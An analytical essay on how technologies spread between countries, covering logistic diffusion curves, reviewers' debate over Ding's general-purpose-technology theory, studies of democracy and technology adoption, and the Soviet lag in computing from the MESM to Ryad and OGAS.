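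Neither the delay nor the eventual intensity describes how quickly a technology spreads among its potential users in between. For that, economists have often used the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, since Zvi Griliches fitted it to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers in 1957. A few users go first, others copy them once the method has proved itself, and growth slows as the remaining non-users become scarce. Suppose that a technology reaches 1 percent of firms in country A in year 0, with a growth rate of 0.15, and 1 percent of firms in country B in year 5, with a growth rate of 0.35. The shares in year *t* are

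A(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−0.15*t*))

B(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−0.35(*t* − 5)))

The 99 appears because a 1 percent share means 99 non-users for every user. B catches up when the two exponents are equal, so 0.15*t* = 0.35(*t* − 5), which gives *t* = 8.75.

| Year | Share of firms in A | Share of firms in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% |
| 15 | 9% | 25% |
| 20 | 17% | 66% |
| 25 | 30% | 92% |

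The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why early rankings can mislead. A leads for almost nine years, but only 3.6 percent of firms in either country use the technology when B overtakes it, and by year 25 A's five-year head start makes very little difference.

The example assumes that every firm eventually adopts. Some never do, so the general formula in Fink and colleagues has a separate term for the share of firms that adopt in the long run. The curve also gives a firm with one computer the same weight as a firm with a thousand. When researchers account for how heavily each adopter uses a technology, as Comin and Mestieri do, the logistic curve usually no longer fits.

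### Steel casting and chemical engineering

The Soviet Union lost its early lead in continuous steel casting. By 1980, it cast 10.7 percent of its steel this way, compared with 59 percent in Japan.

In the older process, a mill pours steel into molds, lets it set, and then reheats the ingots and rolls them into slabs. Continuous casting skips the reheating and wastes less metal. Japanese steelmakers benefited directly from these savings, especially after oil prices rose in 1973, because they imported nearly all their fuel and ore and sold much of their output abroad. Soviet managers had to meet targets set largely in tons. Getting more usable metal from each ton of molten steel did little to meet such a target, and closing a casting shop to rebuild it put the target at risk. Most Soviet steel also still came from open-hearth furnaces, whose large, slow batches were hard to match to a continuous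 caster.

This is good evidence about incentives, but the American case makes it hard to credit markets alone. American mills cast only about 20 percent of their steel continuously in 1980, much closer to the Soviet figure than to the Japanese one. They had a lot of money tied up in older equipment, and their market was hardly growing, while Japanese firms were building new plants with some guidance from their government. A market economy gives firms a reason to adopt a better process, but the age of their plants and the strength of the competition affect how soon they act. Continuous casting is also a process for one industry, so it isn't a direct test of Ding's claim about general-purpose technologies.

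American chemical engineering is a better test of the claim about skills. Before 1914 Germany led the world in chemistry and made more than three-quarters of all synthetic dyes. German firms usually paired research chemists with mechanical engineers, while American universities began to train people to do both jobs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology started a course in chemical engineering in 1888, several other universities followed, and chemical engineers founded a professional institute in 1908.

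Such an engineer learned to design equipment for operations like distilling, filtering and drying, which recur in oil refining, sugar, paper and many other industries. Someone who had solved a problem in one industry could often move to another and apply the same method. Ding argues that this is why Germany's brilliant inventions did not make it the leading economy. In Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen summarize Ding as arguing that the United States gained its advantage by scaling up basic chemical processes across many industries.

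The comparison is useful because both countries had market economies and strong universities, so the form of training is one of the more obvious differences between them. Another difference is that the United States had a much larger home market and abundant oil, coal and ores, which made large-scale processing profitable. Chemical engineering probably helped American industry use these advantages, but it is hard to say how much of the American lead it explains.

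### Objections from reviewers and Ding's replies

The most serious objection to Ding's theory is that it may be circular. Wei and Solingen point out that the book does not specify in advance which arrangements of schools, universities and firms count as effective. If a technology spreads, a historian can always credit some training institution. Ding admits that the book leaves out the precise arrangements and replies that their function has stayed the same even as their form changed. This answers the objection only partly. A proper test would measure a country's training first and then see whether it predicts later use of the technology. The book's statistical chapter on software engineering skills and the spread of computers, which covers a wider range of countries, comes closer to such a test than the historical cases do.

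The political scientist Daniel Drezner complains that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology before it has spread. Ding accepts that forecasts will be imperfect but cites research by Sergio Petralia, who measures how many different classes of patents use the vocabulary of a given technology. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, Ding offers a simpler test. AI is a more general technology than electric vehicles because advances in AI are changing the electric vehicle industry, but not the other way around.

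Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates losers, and the benefits may take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians can wait. In his reply, Ding adds that the gains from broad diffusion are spread thinly over many people, while support for one favored industry creates a small group of winners with a strong reason to lobby. He suggests that decentralized systems might handle this better and might also respond faster when the demand for skills changes. But Ding presents this as a question for further research, so the link between decentralization and good training, which the diffusion argument needs, is the part of the theory with the least evidence.

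Victor Seow, a historian of technology, reads Ding's book as a correction to market-centered accounts. Governments in Ding's cases design curricula, coordinate supply chains and restructure institutions so that a technology can spread. On this reading, firms find uses for the technology but have little reason to train engineers who can leave for a competitor, so governments and universities often have to train them. Seow also asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, since technical systems often look more complete from a distance than they are on the ground. Ding agrees that this deserves study. Uptake is likely to be most overstated where officials earn promotion by reporting that a technology has spread.

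David Kang, an international relations scholar, argues that the Japanese case can be explained without a theory of diffusion. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it could never have matched the American economy in size, whereas China would need only a quarter of American output per person to do so. Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both measures. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent. China's total output is now around 65 percent of the American level. Ding has the stronger argument, at least on productivity, because a small population can't explain why Japanese industries that made computers kept up with their American counterparts while those that used computers fell behind.

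Kang also blames Japan's long stagnation on its politics and its reluctance to reform its economy. This explanation is harder to dismiss, because that reluctance could have slowed both growth and the spread of computers.

Wei and Solingen also suggest that AI may differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly. If an AI system could adapt AI to a firm's needs, the number of trained engineers would matter less than it did for electricity or computers. Firms would still need a reason to change how they operate, so this would weaken the argument from skills more than the argument from competition.

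### Why the theory covers neither weapons nor elections

Ding's question is narrower than the title of his book suggests. In a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he says the book is about how the advances of the First Industrial Revolution made Britain an economic leader, if technology drove its rise. He does not present the book as a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

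The theory has less bearing on national security outside economic competition, as Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee. A general-purpose technology may take decades to raise productivity, while a crash weapons project may finish in three or four years. Diffusion still matters for weapons indirectly, because a country whose ordinary firms already use advanced machinery has more engineers and factories to draw on when its government mobilizes.

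Wei and Solingen ask whether democracies and autocracies respond differently to technological opportunities, but Ding's reply discusses decentralization instead of regime type. Japan was a democracy when it fell behind in the use of computers. Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959, set up a National Computer Board in 1981 to computerize the civil service and train more computer professionals. Most of what Ding's theory requires is competition between firms and enough trained engineers. An authoritarian government can provide these, and an elected government that protects old firms and neglects technical education will lack them.

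## Do democracies adopt new technologies faster across many countries?

Democracies used the internet far more than autocracies did in its early years. In 2000, 12 percent of people were online in the average democracy and 2 percent in the average autocracy. But the democracies were also richer and had different schools, trade and histories, so these averages can't show whether democracy itself caused the gap. Researchers have tried to separate these influences using data from many countries, but their results depend heavily on which technologies they study and which countries they compare.

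### Milner on the early internet

The averages come from *The Digital Divide* (Milner 2006), a study of about 190 countries from 1991 to 2001. Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, mainly measured regime type with the Polity index, which runs from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. For the averages, she counted countries scoring at least 6 as democracies. She also compared countries within the World Bank's income groups.

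| Share of people online in 2000 | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle-income countries | 6% | 2% |
| High-income countries | Nearly 30% | 17% |
| All countries | 12% | 2% |

Democracies were ahead in every income group, so income can't explain the whole gap. It could still explain a good part of it, because the groups are broad. The middle-income group ran from roughly $760 to $9,300 per person in 2000, and its democracies may have been much richer than its autocracies.

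Milner therefore also followed each country over time, using regressions with country fixed effects. These give each country its own baseline, so that geography, language and anything else that stays constant shouldn't affect the result. The regressions also adjusted for income, population and the share of people living in cities, and some versions added telephone lines and internet use in the rest of the world. A one-point rise on the Polity index went with about 3 percent more internet users the next year. With a yes-or-no measure of democracy, the estimate implies about 54 percent more users. That is a large effect, but far smaller than the sixfold gap between the raw averages, most of which must have other causes.

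Even the smaller figure may be too high. Missing data reduced the main regressions to 139 countries, and many countries that became more democratic in the 1990s were opening their economies at the same time. Milner also used a conditional negative binomial model, a kind of regression designed for counts. Paul Allison and Richard Waterman showed in 2002 that this model's "fixed effects" do not fully remove stable differences between countries, so some of what Milner attributes to democracy may reflect lasting features of democratic countries.

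Pippa Norris, a political scientist at Harvard, had reached a different conclusion in 2001 after comparing countries in a single year, 2000. According to Milner, democracy predicted internet use when Norris considered it alone, but the effect became statistically insignificant once she controlled for income and other social conditions. Milner had also found a positive effect in single-year comparisons, so the use of one year does not fully explain the disagreement, and the choice of control variables evidently matters a great deal.

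If rich countries tend to become democratic and also buy more computers, a researcher who ignores income will mistake the effect of wealth for an effect of democracy. But if democracy itself makes countries richer, adjusting for income hides part of its effect. Norris's null result therefore rules out a large effect of democracy at a given level of income, but democracy could still increase adoption by raising incomes.

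### How rulers can block a technology

Milner's explanation is that autocrats have more reason to hold back the internet, because it gives people uncensored information and helps them organize against the government, and more power to do so. An elected government that tried to stop it would face voters, legislators and courts, while an autocrat depends on a narrower group of supporters and can survive slower growth.

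Some governments limited internet use more directly than others. Cuba allowed only a few public institutions to connect, and less than 1 percent of Cubans had an e-mail account in 2000. Jordan taxed access heavily and made its telephone monopoly keep prices high, and fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online. Other governments let people connect but monitored them or filtered what they could read, which makes the service less attractive. In Turkey, which was more democratic, a few conservative members of parliament proposed a closed national network, but the public did not support it and the government refused to act.

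Investors also respond to what a government might do later. A company that builds a network in an autocracy has to consider that the ruler may restrict it next year, and the ruler cannot convincingly promise not to. An autocracy can therefore end up with a smaller network even if its government never blocks anything.

Milner describes these policies in detail, but the regressions measure only regime type, so they can't show that blocking caused the gap. Autocrats also want the growth that new technology brings. China's leaders treated the internet as essential to the economy while working to control it. One test in the early 2000s found that China blocked nearly 19,000 of about 200,000 websites. A government that can filter a network this way has less reason to keep people off it.

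This is probably why the early gap was a poor predictor of long-run adoption. Less than 1 percent of Saudis were online in 2000, and nearly all of them are now. China has more than a billion internet users. Fear of the internet seems to have delayed adoption in these countries by some years, after which their governments accepted it and learned to control how people used it.

### When old producers do the blocking

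Like rulers, the owners of an old technology can lose from a new one. They can lose their whole business, and they may persuade a government to protect them. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, looked for such lobbying in how 20 technologies spread through 23 countries over two centuries.

There are no records of bribes and favors spanning two centuries, so Comin and Hobijn tested the effect of lobbying indirectly. Some inventions were so much better than anything before them that lobbying could hardly have stopped them. The telegraph, for example, cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes. Other inventions, such as the telephone, had a close rival. The telephone was only about three times as fast as the telegraph for typical business tasks, and telegraph companies had expensive lines to protect. If lobbying matters, political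 institutions that make it easy should slow adoption of the telephone more than adoption of the telegraph.

The data fit this prediction. In countries that were less democratic, had weaker courts or were under military rule, technologies with a close rival did worse relative to those without one. This design has an advantage over Milner's, because a country's wealth or culture might speed up the adoption of all new technologies, but it is harder to see why it would favor telephones over telegraphs.

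The 2006 draft of *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, which gives detailed estimates, found no clear average effect of democracy after adjusting for income, schooling and electricity production, so the result does not mean that democracies adopt faster in general. More democratic countries were slower to adopt technologies with no close rival and barely faster to adopt those with one. When Comin and Hobijn relied only on changes within countries, democracies' relative advantage in technologies with a rival fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Another result was more robust. Legislatures with more freedom to make rules slowed the adoption of technologies with a rival, presumably because such legislatures were more useful to lobbyists. Elected legislators therefore do not necessarily side with the new technology.

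The draft's main historical example is the railway in nineteenth-century China. Boat owners and officials who profited from carrying tax rice on the canals lobbied against railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused permits or forced builders to use domestic parts. By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometers of track, while Spain had about 13 times as much on roughly a nineteenth of the land. Spain had been nearly as autocratic as China for much of that time, but its government gave railway builders tax breaks and duty-free imports, and it had no comparable canal trade for railways to threaten. Belgium had both canals and a fairly democratic government, and its railways expanded quickly.

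China was also much poorer than Belgium, and its officials feared that railways would extend foreign control, so canal interests were not the only obstacle. But the Spanish case shows that an autocracy can welcome a new technology when no powerful group stands to lose from it.

Between 1932 and 1945, Japan's military-dominated government protected established firms. It limited output in cotton spinning and made factories leave their newest machines idle for longer than their older ones. Telephone manufacturers, which had learned from American partners, got the government to restrict foreign investment. Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per person, but it then fell behind again and stayed behind until 1960. The draft attributes this to lobbying, although the war and the bombing of Japanese cities must have contributed.

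All 23 countries in the statistical sample are now rich, and neither Russia nor China is among them. The autocracies in the sample are mostly earlier governments of countries like Spain, Portugal and Japan. The study is good evidence that vested interests slow new technologies, but weaker evidence about autocracies that stayed poor or had planned economies.

### Why following countries over time changes the answer

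Cervellati, Naghavi and Toubal (2014) show most clearly how much the method matters in their working paper, *Trade Liberalization, Democratization and Technology Adoption*. They used Comin and Hobijn's data on 83 technologies in 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. When they compared countries with one another, democracies used a typical technology more than four times as much as autocracies did. When they followed each country over time, the advantage disappeared. Use was an estimated 8 percent or so lower after a country democratized, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect.

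The two results come from different kinds of comparison. Norway was a democracy throughout these years and Saudi Arabia was an autocracy, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of democracy from the effects of their other differences. A study with fixed effects estimates the effect of democratization mainly from countries that changed, such as Chile and South Korea, by checking whether they used more technology afterwards than similar trends elsewhere would predict. This is usually the better way to look for a cause, but it misses any benefit that takes longer than the study period to appear. Twenty years may be too short for better schools or courts to affect how firms work. The United States and China also contribute almost nothing to the estimate, because neither changed its regime type between 1980 and 2000.

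Cervellati and colleagues then asked whether democracy affects technology adoption differently in countries that are open to trade. The published version, Cervellati, Naghavi and Toubal (2018), covers 104 countries, leaving out those that were already open democracies at the start, and adjusts for income and population. The table shows the estimates from both versions as levels of technology use, with a closed autocracy set at 100.

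| | 2014 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 100 | 100 |
| Closed democracy | 88 | 98 |
| Open autocracy | 83 | 87 |
| Open democracy | 89 | 107 |

In both versions, democracy helps in an open economy but not in a closed one. In the 2018 version, a country that is already open gains about 23 percent when it democratizes. The effect of democratizing a closed economy was clearly negative in the 2014 version but is indistinguishable from zero in the 2018 version. The estimated effect of both opening the economy and democratizing changes from a loss of 11 percent to a gain of 7 percent. The finding that democracy's effect depends on openness to trade is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the total effect, which varies too much between versions to be relied on.

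The economists explain the pattern by who gains from better manufacturing technology. In their model, the elite of an autocracy live off land or natural resources and employ unskilled workers. When the economy is open, better technology lets factories sell more abroad and attract workers, so the elite have to pay higher wages and have a reason to obstruct the technology. In an open democracy, workers hold the power, and all of them gain. In a closed democracy, factories can't sell the extra goods abroad, so they need fewer workers, unskilled wages fall, and voters may turn against the technology. The data don't measure obstruction or the elite's income, so this explanation remains a theory.

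The study's measure of openness also covers more than trade. A country counts as closed if its average tariff is above 40 percent, if it has a socialist economy, or if it has a state monopoly on its main exports. A country that abandons central planning can therefore count as having opened to trade. Part of the benefit that the study attributes to trade and democracy together may come from combining markets with democracy. Removing 15 former Soviet republics from the 2014 sample hardly changed the results, so the collapse of the Soviet economy alone does not explain them.

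Reverse causation is another possible problem. Telephones and television may help people overthrow a dictator, in which case technology would cause democracy. The 2014 version checked whether technology use was already unusual three or five years before a regime change and found no sign of it. It also dropped communications, transport and finance, the technologies most likely to affect politics. The benefit of combining democracy with openness remained, while the negative effect of democracy in closed economies became insignificant. These checks make simple reverse causation unlikely, but they can't rule out that something else, such as a new generation of reformers, brought both free elections and new machinery.

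### Power plants and patents

Unlike the internet, a power plant does not help people organize protests, though it can anger those who live nearby. In a conference presentation at Cambridge's energy policy group, Clulow (2021) concluded that democracy slows the deployment of both fossil-fuel and low-carbon electricity. Democratic governments have to listen to residents and competing industries. Their leaders also stay in office for about five years on average, compared with twelve for autocrats, so they may have less interest in a plant that takes a decade to build.

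The accompanying draft, *Democracy and Electricity*, follows 131 countries from 1990 to 2018, and its results are weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the simpler version of the analysis, democracy had a significant average effect on only one source of electricity, nuclear power, and that effect was positive. This is surprising, because autocracies should be better at building large, centralized plants that people nearby fear. The effects also differed widely between countries. Democracy was associated with faster growth in coal power in some countries and slower growth in others.

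The negative results appear when the analysis lets the effect of democracy depend on industry's share of electricity use and on how much of each source a country already had. Democracy then seems to slow the adoption of nearly every source, though less where industry is strong. But some of the estimates are impossibly large, so at most their direction is informative. One chart of nuclear power in the draft runs down to minus 250 million terawatt-hours, while the world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year from all sources. Clulow and Reiner (2023), in *Democracy, economic development and low-carbon energy*, later found that democracy raised the shares of solar, wind and hydropower and lowered that of nuclear power in emerging economies, and found the opposite pattern in other countries. These results are not good evidence that either kind of government has a general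 advantage.

Studies of innovation disagree in a similar way. Knutsen (2015), in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run*, argued that dictators who restrict speech to protect themselves also slow the spread of useful ideas, and found faster productivity growth in democracies. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?*, studied 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. They found that democracies produced more innovation, but that becoming democratic did not cause countries to produce more patents, or more original or widely cited ones.

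The two findings are compatible because productivity can rise when firms copy good methods from abroad, which produces no patents. Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology, such as less corruption, so Knutsen's result is only indirect evidence of faster diffusion.

### What autocrats fear and what they want

None of these studies supports a rule that democracies adopt every technology faster. They fit better with a narrower pattern in which autocracies slow technologies that threaten their rulers or the rulers' allies, and may speed up those that serve them. The early internet and the lobbying study give reasonable support for the claim that autocracies slow threatening technologies. The evidence that they speed up useful ones comes mostly from individual cases, such as Spain's railways or, more recently, facial recognition in China. The electricity results are too unstable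 to add much.

A fair test would sort technologies by whether they threaten or serve a ruler before measuring how fast they spread. Otherwise, researchers could too easily label every slow technology a threat. Comin and Hobijn came closest, but they sorted technologies by the danger to old producers rather than to the government. Unlike simple country rankings of AI use, a fair test would also compare both types of technology within the same country, so that income and education affect them alike.

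Many technologies would be hard to sort because they both threaten and help rulers. The internet, for example, helps dissidents find one another but also helps police identify them. A ruler may let such a technology spread while restricting some of its uses, and a count of users would not show those restrictions. The threat also depends on who holds the technology. A ruler has little reason to fear a system that stays inside a government laboratory, so Milner's explanation for slow internet adoption does not imply that crash projects would be slow too.

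## Why did the Soviet Union fall behind in computers?

The Soviet government wanted computers and paid for them from the late 1940s. In its 1961 program, the Communist Party called cybernetics, the science of control and communication, crucial to building communism. By 1985 the state had spent billions of rubles on putting computers into ministries and factories. Yet Soviet plants made only about 800 computers in 1970, while American plants made about 16,000. So fear of a new technology, which helps explain why some autocracies were slow to use the internet, can't be the main reason the Soviet Union fell behind in computers.

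### A good start and a small output

Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev began work on the MESM, a small electronic computer, in 1948 and had it running in 1951. It was the first computer in continental Europe to store its own program, two years after the first British one and a year after the first American ones (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production, with the Strela. Only seven were built, and they did military work such as calculations for the hydrogen bomb.

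At first the United States and the Soviet Union both used computers mainly for scientific and engineering calculations. They diverged in the late 1950s, when American companies discovered that digital computers could handle payrolls, invoices and stock records. Nobody had planned this, and industry forecasts, including IBM's, badly underestimated how many computers businesses would buy. But firms that already sold cash registers and punch-card machines had salesmen all over the country, so they soon learned what customers wanted. The Soviet Union had no such industry. Its engineers also leaned toward analog computers, which represent numbers as voltages or currents. These machines were simple to build and good at solving differential equations, but of little use for keeping accounts.

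The table's counts for the main machines come from Goodman, and its national totals come from the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971).

| Computers | Years | Number built |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet M-20 and M-220 | About 15 years from 1958–59 | Perhaps 3,000 |
| IBM 1400 series | 1960–63 | Over 14,000 |
| Soviet Ural-10 series | 1965 to at least 1972 | Probably under 1,000 |
| IBM System/360 | To 1970 | Over 35,000 |
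| Soviet BESM-6 | 1965–77 | Over 150 |
| All Soviet digital computers | 1955–69 | About 5,200 |
| All American digital computers | 1955–69 | About 90,000 |

Goodman's figure of 3,000 may be much too high. The CIA counted only about 200 M-20s and M-220s by the end of 1970. Goodman's period runs a few years longer, and the agency may have missed some military machines, but 3,000 would be more than half of all the computers the CIA thought the Soviet Union had built by 1969. Even if Goodman was right, the Soviet Union made about 200 of these machines a year, while IBM made about 3,500 of the 1400 series.

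Lower income explains only a small part of the gap. The Soviet economy was roughly half the size of the American one in the late 1960s, but it produced about a twentieth as many computers. The value of Soviet computer output grew about 21 percent a year between 1965 and 1969, slightly faster than that of American output. The Soviet Union had therefore fallen decisively behind earlier, when American businesses first bought computers in large numbers.

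Soviet machines were also harder to use. The BESM-6 had by far the most powerful processor of any Soviet computer in serial production until 1973, yet it was much slower than the American CDC 6600 of 1963–64. Too little memory and unreliable tape drives and printers kept it from running at full speed. Because memory had no room for the software that translates more readable languages, programmers generally had to write in machine language, the numerical code specific to each type of computer, which a physicist could manage but an accountant generally couldn't. When the CIA tabulated 1,220 known Soviet installations in 1970, nearly half were in research institutes and only about a quarter were in production organizations.

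### Copying the IBM 360

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers whose small and large models ran the same programs. A railroad could write a program for a small yard and later use it at a big one. Soviet designers tried something similar with the Ural-10 series, but those machines were hard to program and poorly suited to data processing.

The government then decided to follow IBM. In December 1967 it announced a new family, the Unified System, which most people called Ryad (Russian for "row" or "series") or ES, and it soon pressed its Eastern European allies to take part. East Germany argued for using IBM's design, and the others eventually agreed. The partners built machines that executed the same instructions as IBM's 360 and connected to other equipment in the same way, so that IBM's software would run on them, but they did not copy the 360 component by component.

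This was a very large transfer of knowledge from the technological leader. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of man-years on that software. The Soviet bloc obtained it through published manuals, conferences, legal purchases of small IBM 360 computers and some spying.

Ryad also mobilized 70 to 80 research and production organizations and several hundred thousand workers, engineers and scientists. It went slowly at first. The Minsk plant had to redesign the ES-1020 within two months of making a first small batch. Six of the seven models went on display in Moscow in 1973, but the largest did not enter production until 1977. Goodman judged that the copy had taken as long as IBM needed for the original and was still of lower quality. Even so, several thousand Ryads were running by 1979, and Soviet hardware output was second only to that of American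 companies. Central command had by then largely solved the problem of making computers, but the country was producing more than it could support in the field and still had trouble using them.

Copying foreign computers may have kept the Soviet Union behind, but it can't explain how the gap arose. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) finds that foreign computers were already far superior when the government resolved in 1967 to import them. It argues that this decision led the state to abandon much original research and made its progress depend on its adversaries. A country that waits for IBM's next model before designing its own will always be some years behind. Some Soviet specialists thought that copying was the mistake, and Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". Japanese companies also built machines compatible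 with IBM's 360, and Goodman considered them the most successful users of this strategy. But they had to win customers from IBM, so a working copy was not enough.

### Computers in factories and homes in the 1980s

In 1966 the Soviet government began a program to install computerized management systems at every level of the economy, for tasks such as bookkeeping, supplies and planning. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987) reports that by the end of 1985 enterprises had 3,672 of these systems, enough for about 8 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises. Most of the systems did little beyond accounting. Enterprises installed about 180 a year in the early 1980s, too few for the rapid middle phase of an S-shaped diffusion curve. At that pace, the remaining enterprises would have needed more than two centuries to get one.

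Personal computers were even scarcer. In 1984 the Soviet trade agency quoted an American visitor $17,000 for an Agat, a Soviet version of the Apple, about ten times the price of an Apple. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman 1989) reports that high costs and poor quality made the state give up mass production. Wellman puts planned Soviet output at "tens of thousands" of computers a year. Western factories were making millions a year, so the ratio was something like a hundred to one. Wellman's own estimate of three orders of magnitude is too high because it compares one year of planned Soviet output with all 38 million computers in use in the United States at the end of 1987.

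Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, made computers central to his plans to revive the economy and set up a state committee for computers in 1986. The committee faced an industry split among many ministries. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) counted 30 ministries involved in developing and producing personal computers. The committee had little time to change this before the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

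### How rising quotas discourage new equipment

A Soviet factory manager who met the annual output quota earned a bonus, but planners tended to raise the quota of any plant that exceeded it (Goodman).

Suppose a plant makes 100 units a year and has a quota of 100. The manager earns a bonus of 30 for meeting the quota, plus 1 for each extra unit, and nothing for missing it. New equipment would raise output to 120, but installing it would stop part of the plant and cut output to 90 in the first year. The table compares the results if planners raise the quota to the previous year's output and if they leave it at 100.

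| Year | Output | Quota if it rises | Bonus if the quota rises | Bonus if the quota stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 450 | | 110 | 150 |

A manager who keeps the old equipment makes 400 units over the four years and earns 4 × 30 = 120 in bonuses. The country is better off with the new equipment, but under a rising quota the manager is worse off. The manager never makes up the difference, because from year 3 the annual bonus is 30 with either equipment.

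More generally, installation costs the manager one basic bonus *b*. It then brings in *g* for each of *Δ* extra units in each of the *n* years before the quota catches up. Installing the equipment pays only if

*n* × *g* × *Δ* > *b*

With a rising quota, *n* is 1 and 20 is less than 30, whereas with a fixed quota, *n* is 3 by the end of the example and 60 is more than 30. Planners could therefore solve the problem by promising to keep the quota fixed for several years. But the promise is hard to keep, because in year 2 they learn that the plant can make 120 units, and they need those units elsewhere.

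A manager who does install the equipment also has a reason to hide what it can do. If the plant makes only 110 units in year 2, its next quota will be 110, and it can lose up to 10 units to a late delivery and still earn the bonus. Holding back output this way leaves some of the new capacity unused.

A manager who does nothing keeps the old quota and the old bonus, whereas a firm with competitors would risk losing customers.

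The numbers are invented, and Goodman describes the incentive without measuring its effect, but the incentive fits what Western observers saw in the computer industry. A computer plant's most important target was usually the number of central processors, while printers, tape drives and other attached equipment ranked lower. Soviet processors were fairly well designed, but most breakdowns came from the attached equipment. The CIA thought in 1971 that managers were also relaxing quality standards to reach their output targets. Another cause was that the state had neglected precision mechanics and office machinery for years, and many of the necessary parts were poor.

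Factory managers also had a reason to avoid computers. They survived by hoarding materials, trading favors with other plants and reporting figures that suited them. A computer system that recorded real stocks and deliveries would have given auditors evidence of this. Systems that controlled production processes, such as the flow of chemicals through a plant, revealed little about a manager's dealings. This may be why they spread faster than management systems in the early 1980s, at about 520 a year compared with 180. The comparison isn't exact, because a factory may need several process controllers but only one management system.

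### Computers without service

American computer companies sold help along with their machines. In Goodman's view, IBM led more because of its customer service than because of better hardware, since most buyers were afraid of computers and needed someone to show them what to do. Thousands of other companies wrote software or processed data for customers who could not do it themselves.

A Soviet plant met its target when the computer left the factory. Many customers had to install the machine themselves using thin, error-filled manuals, find their own engineers, and hoard spare parts. They repaired faults by changing the wiring, so programs written for the same model might no longer run. As a result, each computer center had to write most of its own software, little of which was useful elsewhere.

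Goodman cites a Soviet complaint from the 1970s about an agricultural research institute in Uzbekistan. The institute had run an expensive ES-1020 computer for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating. The institute's equipment worked three hours a day, when the norm was fifteen, and another computer at its Bukhara branch had stood idle since 1974. Replacing a faulty part could take a year, compared with hours or days in the United States. Published complaints probably came from the worst places, but even the best ones, which Western visitors tended to see, had trouble getting service.

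Military customers, the secret police and the party itself did not put up with this, because they had the power to make a supplier respond, which an ordinary factory lacked. The party could also rescue a few favored projects, but not thousands of computer centers.

### Rival ministries and the national network

By the CIA's count, the Soviet Union had put about 40 models of computer into use by 1970, even though central planning should at least make it easier to standardize. Total production was about 6,000 machines, an average of around 150 per model. Workers assembled many of them in small batches, and no two Ural-2s were exactly alike. The Ministry of the Radio Industry built several of the main lines, while the ministry responsible for instruments and automation developed its own.

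The same rivalry affected plans for a national computer network. In 1959, Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialized in military computing, proposed that military computer centers process economic data in peacetime. Gerovitch says in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the armed forces refused to mix military and civilian work. Kitov had bypassed his superiors and written to the party leadership, and according to Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*, his second letter led to his fall from favor.

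Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the cybernetics institute in Kiev, proposed a larger plan in 1962, later known as the All-State Automated System or OGAS. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes its three levels: a center in Moscow, up to 200 regional centers and up to 20,000 local terminals, all connected by telephone lines. Planners would receive current figures from factories and use computers to adjust the plan. Officials in Washington took the idea seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an aide to President Kennedy, warned that computers might give the Soviet Union "a radically new production technology" by 1970. Ding describes how the West overestimated Soviet technology, and this warning is another example.

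The government approved plans for a network of computer centers in 1963, but the hardware wasn't available, and both the Central Statistical Administration, which collected economic data, and Gosplan, the state planning agency, wanted to run the network. Glushkov presented the full scheme, OGAS, to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, on October 1, 1970. S4E's *Russia’s Pre-US Internet Project and the Broad History of the Russian Internet* reports that his two most powerful supporters, party leader Leonid Brezhnev and Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin, were absent, and that Finance Minister Vasily Garbuzov opposed the expense. The party congress of 1971 endorsed OGAS in principle, but each ministry built its own, largely incompatible system.

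In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) blames the Soviet failure to build a national computer network on "unregulated competition" among institutions protecting themselves. The American government, by contrast, paid researchers to cooperate on ARPANET, which went online in 1969 and was the forerunner of the internet. Peters sees this as a reversal of how capitalists and socialists were expected to behave.

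This finding fits neither argument well. The command argument assumes that leaders can overrule ministries, but Soviet leaders did not, just as they had let rocket designers quarrel over the Moon landing. The diffusion argument can't credit ARPANET to markets, because the US Defense Department paid for it. Rivalry between Soviet ministries also led them to duplicate work without much pressure to improve, since a ministry with a bad computer system had no customers to lose.

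Still, ARPANET is a poor comparison for OGAS. It connected only four research computers at the end of 1969, and the US government was not trying to run the whole economy through it. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of Peters's book, notes that Western civilian networks were also fragmented until the 1980s. Peters told the BBC in *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) that the Soviet armed forces did build working networks. Soviet engineers therefore had at least some of the necessary skills, but a military network serves a single customer that can order its units to use it.

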